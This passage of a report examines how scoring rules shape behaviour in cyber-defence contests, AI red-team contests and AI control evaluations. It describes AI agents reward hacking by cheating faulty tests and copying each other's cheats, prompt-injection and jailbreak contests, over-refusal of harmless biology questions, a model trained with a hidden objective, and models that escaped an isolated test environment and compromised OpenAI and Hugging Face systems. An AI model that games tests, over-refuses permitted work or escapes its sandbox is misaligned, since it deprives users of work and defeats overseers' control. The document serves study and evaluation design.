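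Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because its submissions were less accurate. Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points because only about 32% of its patches and 62% of its proofs were right, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Theori's mistakes came mostly in bursts on a few projects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. If so, the loss came from a fault in the system rather than a deliberate risk.

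Teams could also lose points by being too cautious. The organisers sent the systems 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false, and asked them to judge each one. Trail of Bits answered only when it had its own proof, so it judged one report and earned one point. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on a language model to judge the reports, got 10 of the 13 right and earned 9.7 points. Trail of Bits behaved like a blue team that reports only intrusions it is certain of, but the penalty for a wrong answer was too small to justify leaving the other 12 reports unanswered.

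The ranking is a poor guide to which strategy best suited the scoring system. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped earning points partway through, probably after a very large project filled their disks.

Judging whether a repair was correct was harder than the scoring makes it seem. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents and asked experts to examine the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38% of those from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, and 46% of those from the other agent. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting its cause. Another prevented a crash but gave images the wrong colours along their edges. DARPA banned the crudest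 fixes of this kind, such as removing every command that frees memory to stop a memory fault, but someone still has to read a patch to notice the subtler ones. In exercises with human defenders, a service check would also miss many of them.

Events since the contest support giving repairs more weight than discoveries. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic offers its strongest models to security researchers to help them find and repair software flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November 2026. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 listed as reported to the software's maintainers.

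KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws as repaired, including repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. Even with these, the total is only about 12% of the flaws reported. The count excludes flaws that companies found and repaired in their own products, so the true share may be higher.

The main shortage is of people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic has also sent unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Under DARPA's formula, a system with that accuracy would lose only about 10% of its points if the other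 15 reports were all correct. That penalty looks too mild when somebody has to read every report.

### Defenders that learn from a reward

A defender trained by reinforcement learning starts without a strategy. It tries actions in a simulated network, receives a reward after each step, and gradually learns to choose the actions that led to the highest total reward. It therefore tests a scoring formula more directly than a system whose designers chose a strategy in advance.

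The CAGE challenges are public contests for autonomous defenders, most of which are trained this way. In the early challenges, the defender could inspect a machine, remove malicious software or restore the machine from a clean copy. At every step it lost points for each machine the attacker controlled, more for servers than for workstations, and it lost many more if the attacker disrupted the most important server. It also lost points for restoring a machine, because this interrupts people's work, much as a blue team loses points for a revert.

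*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) uses a similar reward for a different simulation:

reward at each step = −(cost of all defences switched on) − (value of all flags lost in that step).

The defender loses points at every step that a defence is on, to reflect the trouble it causes users, but is penalised for a lost flag only once. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step for the defence and 50 points for losing the flag it protects. Keeping the defence on for a game of 100 steps would lose 100 points, so a defender that maximises its reward won't do this even if it is certain to lose the flag otherwise. With 20 steps left, switching the defence on is worthwhile if the chance of losing the flag without it is above 40%. The best strategy is to leave the flag exposed at first and protect it late, or when an attack looks imminent. That may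 be sensible for a defence that causes users a lot of trouble, but only if the designers have set the right penalties for both using the defence and losing the flag.

Researchers call rewards like these dense, because the defender gains or loses points for many events. A sparse reward covers only the result the designers want. Bates (2025), in *Less is more?*, trained defenders in an established simulator with one typical dense reward and two sparse ones, then compared them using a separate score. The sparse rewards produced better defenders and more stable training, especially when the defender earned points for a network free of intruders.

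*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) extended the comparison to two simulators, networks of various sizes and two families of learning algorithm. Defenders trained with sparse rewards were again more effective, and they also took fewer risks. More surprisingly, they could use actions with significant downsides sparingly even though the reward did not penalise those actions. One possible reason is that a needless action wastes a turn the defender could have used against the attacker.

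A dense reward can encourage a defender to leave an intruder in place. Suppose restoring a workstation loses 1 point and leaving an intruder on it loses 0.1 points per step. If fewer than ten steps remain, the defender will score higher by leaving the intruder alone. A defender that instead earns a point for each step with a clean network should restore the machine immediately.

Sparse rewards worked only if they matched the goal and the defender received them often enough during training. A beginner that never clears the network gets no reward whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions help. The reward for a clean network also gives no credit for protecting nine machines out of ten when the tenth can't be saved, a weakness these experiments may not have tested.

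Human players need much more feedback on each mistake than a program does, because a program can play thousands of practice games, while many people take part in Locked Shields once a year. These results therefore don't mean that organisers should give a blue team a single mark for a clean network. Organisers could score results, such as working services and safe data, and give advice on individual techniques without points. Bates and colleagues' findings make this worth trying with people, although people may not respond as the programs did.

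### Language-model agents as defenders

Language-model agents start with a good deal of security knowledge and take instructions in ordinary language. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested them in 15-minute attack-and-defence contests. The table shows how the defence's success rate fell as the definition of success became stricter. The numbers of runs are calculated from the percentages and the sample size of 46.

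| What counts as success | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent patches a vulnerability | 54.3% | 25 |
| It also keeps the service fully available | 23.9% | 11 |
| It also prevents every intrusion | 15.2% | 7 |

More than half of the agents that patched something therefore failed to keep the service fully available. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, but it could explain the difference between 11 and 7 runs. The short time limit probably added to the failures, since agents had little time to test a patch after installing it.

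The choice of measure also affects whether attack or defence looks easier. Attackers gained initial access in roughly 17–43% of cases, allowing for sampling error, so an organiser who counted patches would conclude that the agents were better at defence. This advantage disappears if success requires a working service. Because the experiment applied three standards to the same runs, it shows how much a patch count can miss. It does not show how the agents would have behaved if they had known that availability would decide their score.

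Instructions can at least encourage an agent to keep services available. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) prompts its defending agent to patch without breaking functions, back up files before changing them and regularly check its service status and score. An agent that follows these instructions can notice that a patch has broken a service and undo the patch. It can also keep trying changes until the status reads "OK", even if users could not work with the result. The blue teams in the NSA's exercise could not keep adjusting to their security scores in this way, because they learned those scores only at the end of each period.

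More recent work tests defenders across whole networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares three arrangements: one agent on a machine at a critical point in the network, a separate agent on every machine, and one agent with full control of every machine. It measures the attacker's success by flags taken or machines fully compromised. If these were the only measures, an agent could get a perfect result by making every machine unreachable, and the agent with full control could do so most easily. Comparing the three arrangements would therefore require service checks as well.

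The AI team at the western student final in March 2026 had to do all the work of a human blue team. It submitted many inject answers, most of them poor. This is a reasonable strategy if bad answers lose no points, but the model may instead have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones. To find out which, someone would have to rerun the same agents with a penalty for bad answers.

### How cheating spreads between agents

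Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what agents knew about how their work would be accepted. The 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, used programming problems rather than network defence. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass this test, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the fault. Vaid calls the forbidden shortcut cheating, and it resembles a blue team's fake mail server.

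Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams during the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence that only the teams had received, which said the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The ban on cheating was the same in both cases, so telling agents how the scoring worked was enough to make the ban less effective.

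Once agents could see each other's work, cheating spread quickly. The two rows on warnings come from one experiment and share a baseline. Each of the other rows comes from a different experiment, so its entries can be compared only within the row.

| What Vaid changed | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents saw a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", not only honest work | 4% | 94% |
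| A note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Agents had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 32% | 70% |
| An honest agent posted one warning | 76% | 15% |
| Honest agents posted two warnings | 76% | 3% |

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, probably because even a rejected cheat shows others how to pass the test. Warnings worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when they could see an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed the same cheat as accepted.

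Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents tested cheated. Cheating did carry over to a new problem within a single conversation, but it mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

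The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. These rates therefore can't be used as estimates for software agents in general, let alone people. Psychologists have found that people also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. But a student who cheats risks disqualification and a damaged reputation, while Vaid's agents faced no comparable loss. Blue teams also usually can't see how their rivals defend during play, so a trick has fewer chances to spread.

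Faked services could spread much faster inside a single AI team. If the agents share a record of what has passed the service checks, they could all copy one fake mail server that passed. Organisers could test this at a rehearsal by adding a fake service to the shared record, labelled "accepted" for some teams and "rejected" for others, and counting how many agents copy it. They could then repeat the test with a check that sends and retrieves a real message, so that the fake no longer earns points.

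## What the metrics of AI red-team contests reward

In an AI red-team contest, participants try to make an AI model break a rule that its developers have set. The model may be a chatbot or an agent, which can also use tools such as email or a web browser. A judge, usually another AI program, decides whether each attack worked. The organisers award prizes and often rank the models. The developers act as the blue team, but they mostly respond to the score after the contest, when they train the next version.

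The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. It depends on what counts as an attempt, how many tries an attacker gets, who judges and which rules the attackers try to break, and changing any of these can change the rate severalfold.

### What counts as an attempt

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest held by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants attacked 13 models by planting instructions in material that an agent would read while working for someone else. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

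Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues sensibly use the per-attempt rate to compare models, since the per-submission rate depends partly on how well attackers can guess what the judge will accept.

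The choice of measure also affects how far apart two models seem to be.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Harmful actions per attempt, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Behaviours that somebody broke at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude in the first row, about eight times in the second and less than three times in the third. A criminal who sends one email to a million strangers cares about the rate per attempt, while someone with months to break into a particular company cares more about whether any attack works at all.

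Two reports on the same contest can also give different success rates. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, at a contest in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on that contest, gives an average of 12.7%. The paper may have averaged the rates for separate behaviours, which would give a rarely attempted behaviour as much weight as a popular one. If attackers succeed in 9 of 900 attempts at one behaviour and 30 of 100 at another, the overall rate is 3.9%, but the average of the two rates is 15.5%.

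### How many tries an attacker gets

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working each time, regardless of what happened before. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% for 10 tries and 87% for 100. A developer could truthfully describe the same model as resisting 98% of attacks or as giving way to 87% of persistent attackers.

In practice, tries are rarely independent. An average success rate of 2% across 100 forbidden requests could mean that two requests work every time and the other 98 never do. An attacker who tried each request 100 times would succeed with only those two. Single-try rates therefore can't show how a model will hold up against someone who keeps trying.

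In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied how random a model's answers were and measured how often requests worked within one try and within 49. The single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the 49-try rate rose with the randomness because more requests went from having practically no chance of working to having a small one.

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't show which method is better. In another test, they repeated each request up to 50 times without altering it, and 83% of the requests succeeded at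 least once, a rate that new attack methods should at least beat.

### Who judges, and what counts as harmful

Judges make two kinds of mistake. Let a be the true success rate, d the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

da + f(1 − a).

When attacks rarely work, false positives can outnumber the successes that the judge correctly counts. Suppose the judge reads every attempt, recognizes 90% of successful attacks (d) and wrongly counts 2% of failed ones as successes (f). A model with a true attack success rate of 1% then gets a reported rate of 2.9%, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% gets 2.4%. Attacks succeed half as often against the second model, but its reported rate is only about 15% lower.

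The judge's mistakes may also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models succeed equally often (50%), and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so its verdicts give a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

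Human review only partly corrects the automatic judge's mistakes. At the 2025 contest, participants could ask experts from the UK AI Security Institute to reconsider an attack that the judge had rejected. Nobody had a reason to appeal a success that the judge had wrongly accepted, so appeals could only raise the count of successful attacks.

The attack success rate depends just as much on which requests are listed as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 requests that an earlier study had used as examples of harmful ones. One asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, which no reasonable reading of the companies' rules forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Answering the two acceptable requests complies with the policy but raises a model's attack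 success rate.

### Whether rates from different studies can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates are comparable if they estimate the same thing and both measurements are valid. They show that well-known studies have failed one condition or the other.

Comparisons within one contest are easier to defend. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied which model each participant saw first, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. But attackers could still switch between models freely, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. At the 2025 contest, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, after attackers had practised on other models, and this may have raised the success rate of attacks on o3.

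Comparing one year with another is harder because the attackers change too. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that models had become much more robust since 2024. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. A lower success rate could therefore reflect more robust models or a smaller pool of attackers.

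Automated attackers don't fully solve this problem. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran an attacking program on 85 recorded tasks. The report warns against firm comparisons with other models, partly because the program had trained against Claude models and may be better at attacking them.

Small tests add further uncertainty, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem for rare events. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

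### What the prizes led attackers to look for

The spring 2025 contest offered $171,800 for attacks that elicited any of 44 forbidden behaviours from 22 models. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* tied about three quarters of the money to how many successful attacks, or "breaks", a participant found.

| Prize category | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 |
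| Pools shared out equally per break | $45,000 |
| First to break every new behaviour on a model | $25,800 |
| Reports of wrongly refused requests | $10,000 |
| Newcomers' first breaks | $5,000 |

A participant could score once for each behaviour on each model. No prize depended on how much harm a successful attack would do, so getting a homework helper to write a student's whole assignment counted as much as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. An attacker who wanted prize money therefore had reason to start with whatever was easiest, as a blue team does when all flags have equal value.

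Once an attack worked, the best next step was to try it on other models and behaviours. The top five participants all finished with 924 breaks. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every behaviour on every model that counted towards the ranking, and speed decided their places. By then the ranking no longer showed whether a participant had one widely reusable attack or hundreds of separate discoveries.

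Reusable attacks are worth finding because real criminals would reuse them. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one participant submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on 21 behaviours and nine models. The scoring rule's main fault was that it ignored severity. Nobody ran the same contest with different prizes, so it is unknown how much the money changed what participants looked for.

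Microsoft (2024) rewarded difficulty in a contest on attacking an email assistant. It had 40 levels, each with a different combination of task, model and defence. If n teams solved a level, and i of them did so before a given team, that team earned

points = max(30,000, 40,000 × 0.95ⁱ) × 0.85ⁿ.

A team that was the only one to solve a level earned 34,000 points. If ten teams solved it, the first earned about 7,900 and the last about 5,900. A team could therefore earn more from one level that no other team solved than from four levels that ten teams solved. This scoring encouraged attackers to target the strongest defences, but not necessarily to look for the most harmful failures, since every level involved making the assistant send an email that its user had not requested.

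OpenAI's bounties for biological risks reward a few serious breaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its forbidden questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI (2026) has since raised the reward for a universal break to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private. A researcher with a 1% chance of finding one would earn $500 on average. Gray Swan's pools paid $1 to $5 a break in the cases its rules describe, so earning $500 would have taken 100 to 500 breaks.

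The bounty gives people a reason to spend weeks on one dangerous weakness. However, someone who gets nine of the ten answers receives a smaller award only at OpenAI's discretion. If nobody wins, outsiders can't tell whether the model is strong or whether few people tried.

A larger set of breaks can even be a worse basis for improving a model. *PIPETTE* (2026) compares two automated tools that developers can use to generate attacks for training. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that one tool broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection, then tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks already known to be vulnerable. In the worst case for each copy, the model trained on the larger collection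 was hijacked 19 times and the model trained on the smaller one 11 times.

With only 40 tasks, that difference could be due to chance, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four set-ups. The researchers suspect the tools kept rewording a few techniques, since both tools check for variety by measuring differences in wording. The researchers' own system gives its attacking tool an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. Contest organisers could do the same for people, although judges would have to decide which techniques are new.

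### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a developer who cares only about that rate should make the model refuse any request that might be harmful. In 2025, Gray Swan set aside $10,000, or 6% of the prize money, for reports of wrongful refusals, but its published ranking of the models did not take them into account.

An earlier contest did test whether defences left a model useful. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that teams submitted 72 defences and the organisers accepted 44 after checking their usefulness. The best defence was the one the fewest attackers broke. A minimum usefulness requirement excludes a model that refuses everything, but still gives defenders a reason to give up any usefulness above the minimum for a little more protection.

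Wrongful refusal remains common in some fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology research questions to several models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of them, and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Neither result shows much ability to tell harmless questions from risky ones. The researchers classed 12 of the questions as benign and asked each five times, and Claude refused 55 of those 60 times (92%). With so few benign questions, that rate may not hold for biology in general. Refusals also depended on the wording around a question. Amazon's Nova Pro refused fewer than 1% of the questions in the standard version and 87% in one of the alternatives.

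Counting refusals is about as difficult as counting successful attacks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a search for typical refusal phrases with a judge's reading of the answers. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 33% by the search and 21% by the judge, and the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Claude Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational way that the search missed, and its rate was 7% by the search and 12% by the judge.

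The same study counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by a filter that screens requests. On a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Users get no answer in either case, but a developer who saw only the combined 23.6% might retrain the model when the filter was responsible for most of the unanswered requests.

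Whether extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day, ten of them attacks. A cautious model lets 0.5% of attacks through and refuses 20% of harmless requests. A more permissive one lets 2% through and refuses 2%. The cautious model prevents 0.15 more successful attacks a day and refuses about 1,800 more harmless requests, or roughly 12,000 for each additional attack it prevents. That could be acceptable if the attack would help somebody make a biological weapon, but not if it would only get a customer an undeserved discount.

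Researchers can also measure how well a defended agent does ordinary work, to check whether the defence makes it less useful. *PIPETTE* describes a defence that trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average in a public test of everyday tasks. One of the protected models also completed 65.0% of its tasks without an attack, compared with 61.9% before the training. The gain is small and may be due to chance, but the defence evidently didn't work by making the agent refuse more.

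The defence was weaker against attackers who could revise their attempts. Attackers with about 250 tries broke as many as 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. A developer who reported only the results from ready-made attacks would have made the defence look at least twenty times as strong.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In all these contests, attackers know which rule they must make the model break. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave investigators the harder task of finding out what was wrong with a model. They first taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that this training had not covered.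 The researchers had deliberately given it a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to uncover the objective. A team that noticed chocolate in unsuitable recipes still had to explain why it was there, and finding more such recipes would not have helped. This criterion rewards investigation much more than a count of breaks does, because a participant in Gray Swan's contest could win without knowing why an attack worked.

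Three teams succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team failed, probably because it could only send the model messages, although one team is too few to rule out skill or luck. The training data also contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited, and investigators might find no such clues if a model had developed an objective by accident.

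Every team examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the game couldn't measure how often the teams would have accused a harmless one. Organisers could measure this by including several ordinary models and deducting points for false accusations.

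## Writing the score for an AI control evaluation

An AI control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI model, whereas red-team contests and audits test the model itself. Evaluators mix attacks with ordinary tasks to find out whether the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

AI developers already rely on AI agents for their own work. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that agents inside these companies pursue aims nobody intended. The agents have to be useful as well as safe, so scoring their safeguards is more like scoring a blue team at Locked Shields than counting successful attacks.

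### How the categories match

| Cyber exercise | Control evaluation | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and usability | Useful work done | Honest tasks completed to a standard that users accept |
| Integrity | Harm prevented | Attacks stopped, graded by the damage they would have done |
| Incident reports | Accurate alerts and accounts | Share of alerts that are right, and agreement with the log |
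| Legal and management tasks | Escalation, meaning that the right people hear of a problem and act | Time until somebody stops the system, and correct notices to outsiders |

Safeguards that block everything an agent does prevent attacks but also stop useful work, just as unplugging a server does. Organisers therefore need to include legitimate tasks in the same run and have people check the results, as the simulated users do at Locked Shields.

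Written accounts are easier to mark in an AI control evaluation than in a cyber exercise, because evaluators can log everything a model does, while human attackers forget to write things down.

Evaluators can also put a model back into the same situation as often as they like, while a blue team plays each Locked Shields once. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal work, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers considered everything they missed to be minor. Reruns let organisers compare defenders on identical cases, so no defender faces a better attacker than the others. But developers can tune their safeguards to cases they have replayed, so the final score should come from new cases. Judgements of severity are also more convincing if reviewers make them before knowing which attacks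 the safeguards missed.

The attackers are a bigger problem for the comparison. The red team at Locked Shields is probably stronger than most real intruders, but the attacker in a control evaluation is often a current model standing in for a more capable one, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test. Apollo Research studies whether models work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the limitations of testing only a finished model. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. An evaluation of the software alone would not show whether staff read the alerts.

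### The price of a missed attack

Suppose evaluators give three invented defenders the same 950 honest tasks and 50 attacks.

| Defender | Tasks completed | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 (63.2%) | 49 (98%) | 1 | 1.61 |
| B | 900 (94.7%) | 42 (84%) | 8 | 1.79 |
| C | 940 (98.9%) | 20 (40%) | 30 | 1.39 |

A wins if the organisers count only the attacks stopped, C wins if they count only the work done, and B wins if they add the two rates. C also wins if they use the share of all 1,000 cases handled correctly, which sounds like a neutral rule. C gets 960 right, B gets 942 and A gets 649. A developer who adjusts the safeguards until the score stops rising will end up close to whichever defender scores highest under the chosen formula.

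The rules differ in how many completed tasks a missed attack costs. If we call this number h, then

score = tasks completed − h × attacks missed.

A scores 600 − h, B scores 900 − 8h and C scores 940 − 30h. C is best when h is below about 1.8, B is best when h is between about 1.8 and 43, and A is best when h is above about 43.

Counting correct cases sets h at 1. Adding the rates sets it at 19, because each honest task is worth 1/950 and each attack 1/50. With 990 honest tasks and 10 attacks, adding the rates would set h at 99. Organisers who add the rates therefore set the weight given to harm when they decide how many attacks to run, even if they don't mean to.

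Multiplying the two rates also puts B first, but the weight of a missed attack then varies between defenders. One more missed attack lowers A's score as much as losing 12 completed tasks, B's as much as losing 21 and C's as much as losing 47. The defender with the worst security gains the most from improving it, which seems reasonable. But the organisers still haven't asked how much damage the attack would do.

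That depends on the attack. Losing a test file might matter as much as two unfinished tasks, while almost no amount of office work would make up for a stolen copy of the model. Suppose 45 of the attacks are minor, with an h of 2, and five are grave, with an h of 500. If all eight of B's misses are minor and A's only miss is grave, B wins by 884 to 100. If one of B's eight misses is grave and A's is minor, A wins by 598 to 386, even though each missed the same number of attacks as before.

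Real attacks will presumably be much rarer than one case in twenty. If there is one for every 10,000 honest tasks, and the defenders perform as they did in the test, the penalty for a missed attack has to be about 960 tasks before B outscores C, and about 22,600 before A outscores B. Even the higher penalty would be too low for a catastrophe. Organisers can run as many attacks as they need to measure the miss rate, but they should then recalculate the score for the mix of attacks and honest tasks they expect in normal use.

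### What fifty attacks can show

A defender that stops all 50 attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 6%, because at that rate it would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect result. Defender A missed one attack, so its true miss rate could be as high as 9%. If a repeat of the test gave A three misses and B eight again, h would have to be above 60, instead of 43, for A to beat B.

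A defender would have to stop about 3,000 attacks in a row to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. This number assumes that the attacks are independent. Fifty versions of the same idea give little more evidence than one about what else a model might try.

A stronger attacker could also change the result. Suppose one gets past A five times and B twenty times. A then beats B for any h above 20. With this much uncertainty, organisers would do better to publish results for several attackers and several values of h than a single total.

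### Alerts and accounts

Suppose false alarms explain every honest task that the three defenders failed to complete. Then A raised 399 alerts (12% correct), B raised 92 (46%), and C raised 30 (67%). If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, A's would take about 66 hours and B's about 15. C has the most accurate alerts but stops the fewest attacks, so alert accuracy is a poor score by itself.

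In normal use, most of B's alerts would be false. With one attack for every 10,000 honest tasks, B would raise about 526 false alarms for each attack and miss 16% of attacks. An employee who dismissed every alert would almost always be right, so employees may get into the habit of ignoring them. Organisers could counter this by planting harmless test attacks in everyday work and scoring whether anyone responds.

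As with incident reports, penalizing errors can discourage early warnings, so judges should not score a short first alert. The fuller account should explain what the model attempted, what it reached and what the team still doesn't know. Judges can compare each of these with the log.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's incident plan accepts warnings from employees and users as well as from automated monitoring. An evaluation that scores only the monitoring software leaves out warnings from people, such as an engineer who notices something odd and isn't sure whom to tell.

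### Who can stop the system, and how fast

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all the company's research jobs that run models, and if the system fails, their output stops too.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to halt the model. If an alert goes unread for 20 minutes and the reader then takes five minutes to decide, the model has had more than 25 minutes to act, and the halt itself accounts for about 2% of that time. Organisers should therefore start the clock at the first harmful action, which they can find in the log.

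Some halts need no decision. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, mentions that jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping automatically saves the 25 minutes but interrupts honest work whenever the detector raises a false alarm.

When a person decides whether to halt the AI, the score's penalty for harm determines how sure that person should be of an attack, so staff learn to wait if the penalty is low. Suppose a halt loses ten honest tasks, worth one point each, and would prevent an attack that subtracts h points. Halting raises the expected score if the chance of a real attack is above 10/h, which is 53% when h is 19 and 10% when h is 100.

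An evaluation can also test whether staff have the authority to stop the model in practice. The organisers might announce that the responsible manager is on a long flight, then see whether the person on duty stops the model or spends an hour looking for someone to approve it.

### The duty to notify

Some incidents harm people outside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one that began during internal cybersecurity tests. Models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

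The laws on reporting such incidents are new. Fortune (2026) notes that the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety policy. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and TensorFeed reports that its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table lists the deadlines in the laws as enacted.

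| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |

OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices, including incident response, fit the California law and the EU code. The rules may change again, since OpenAI is also asking Congress for mandatory national requirements.

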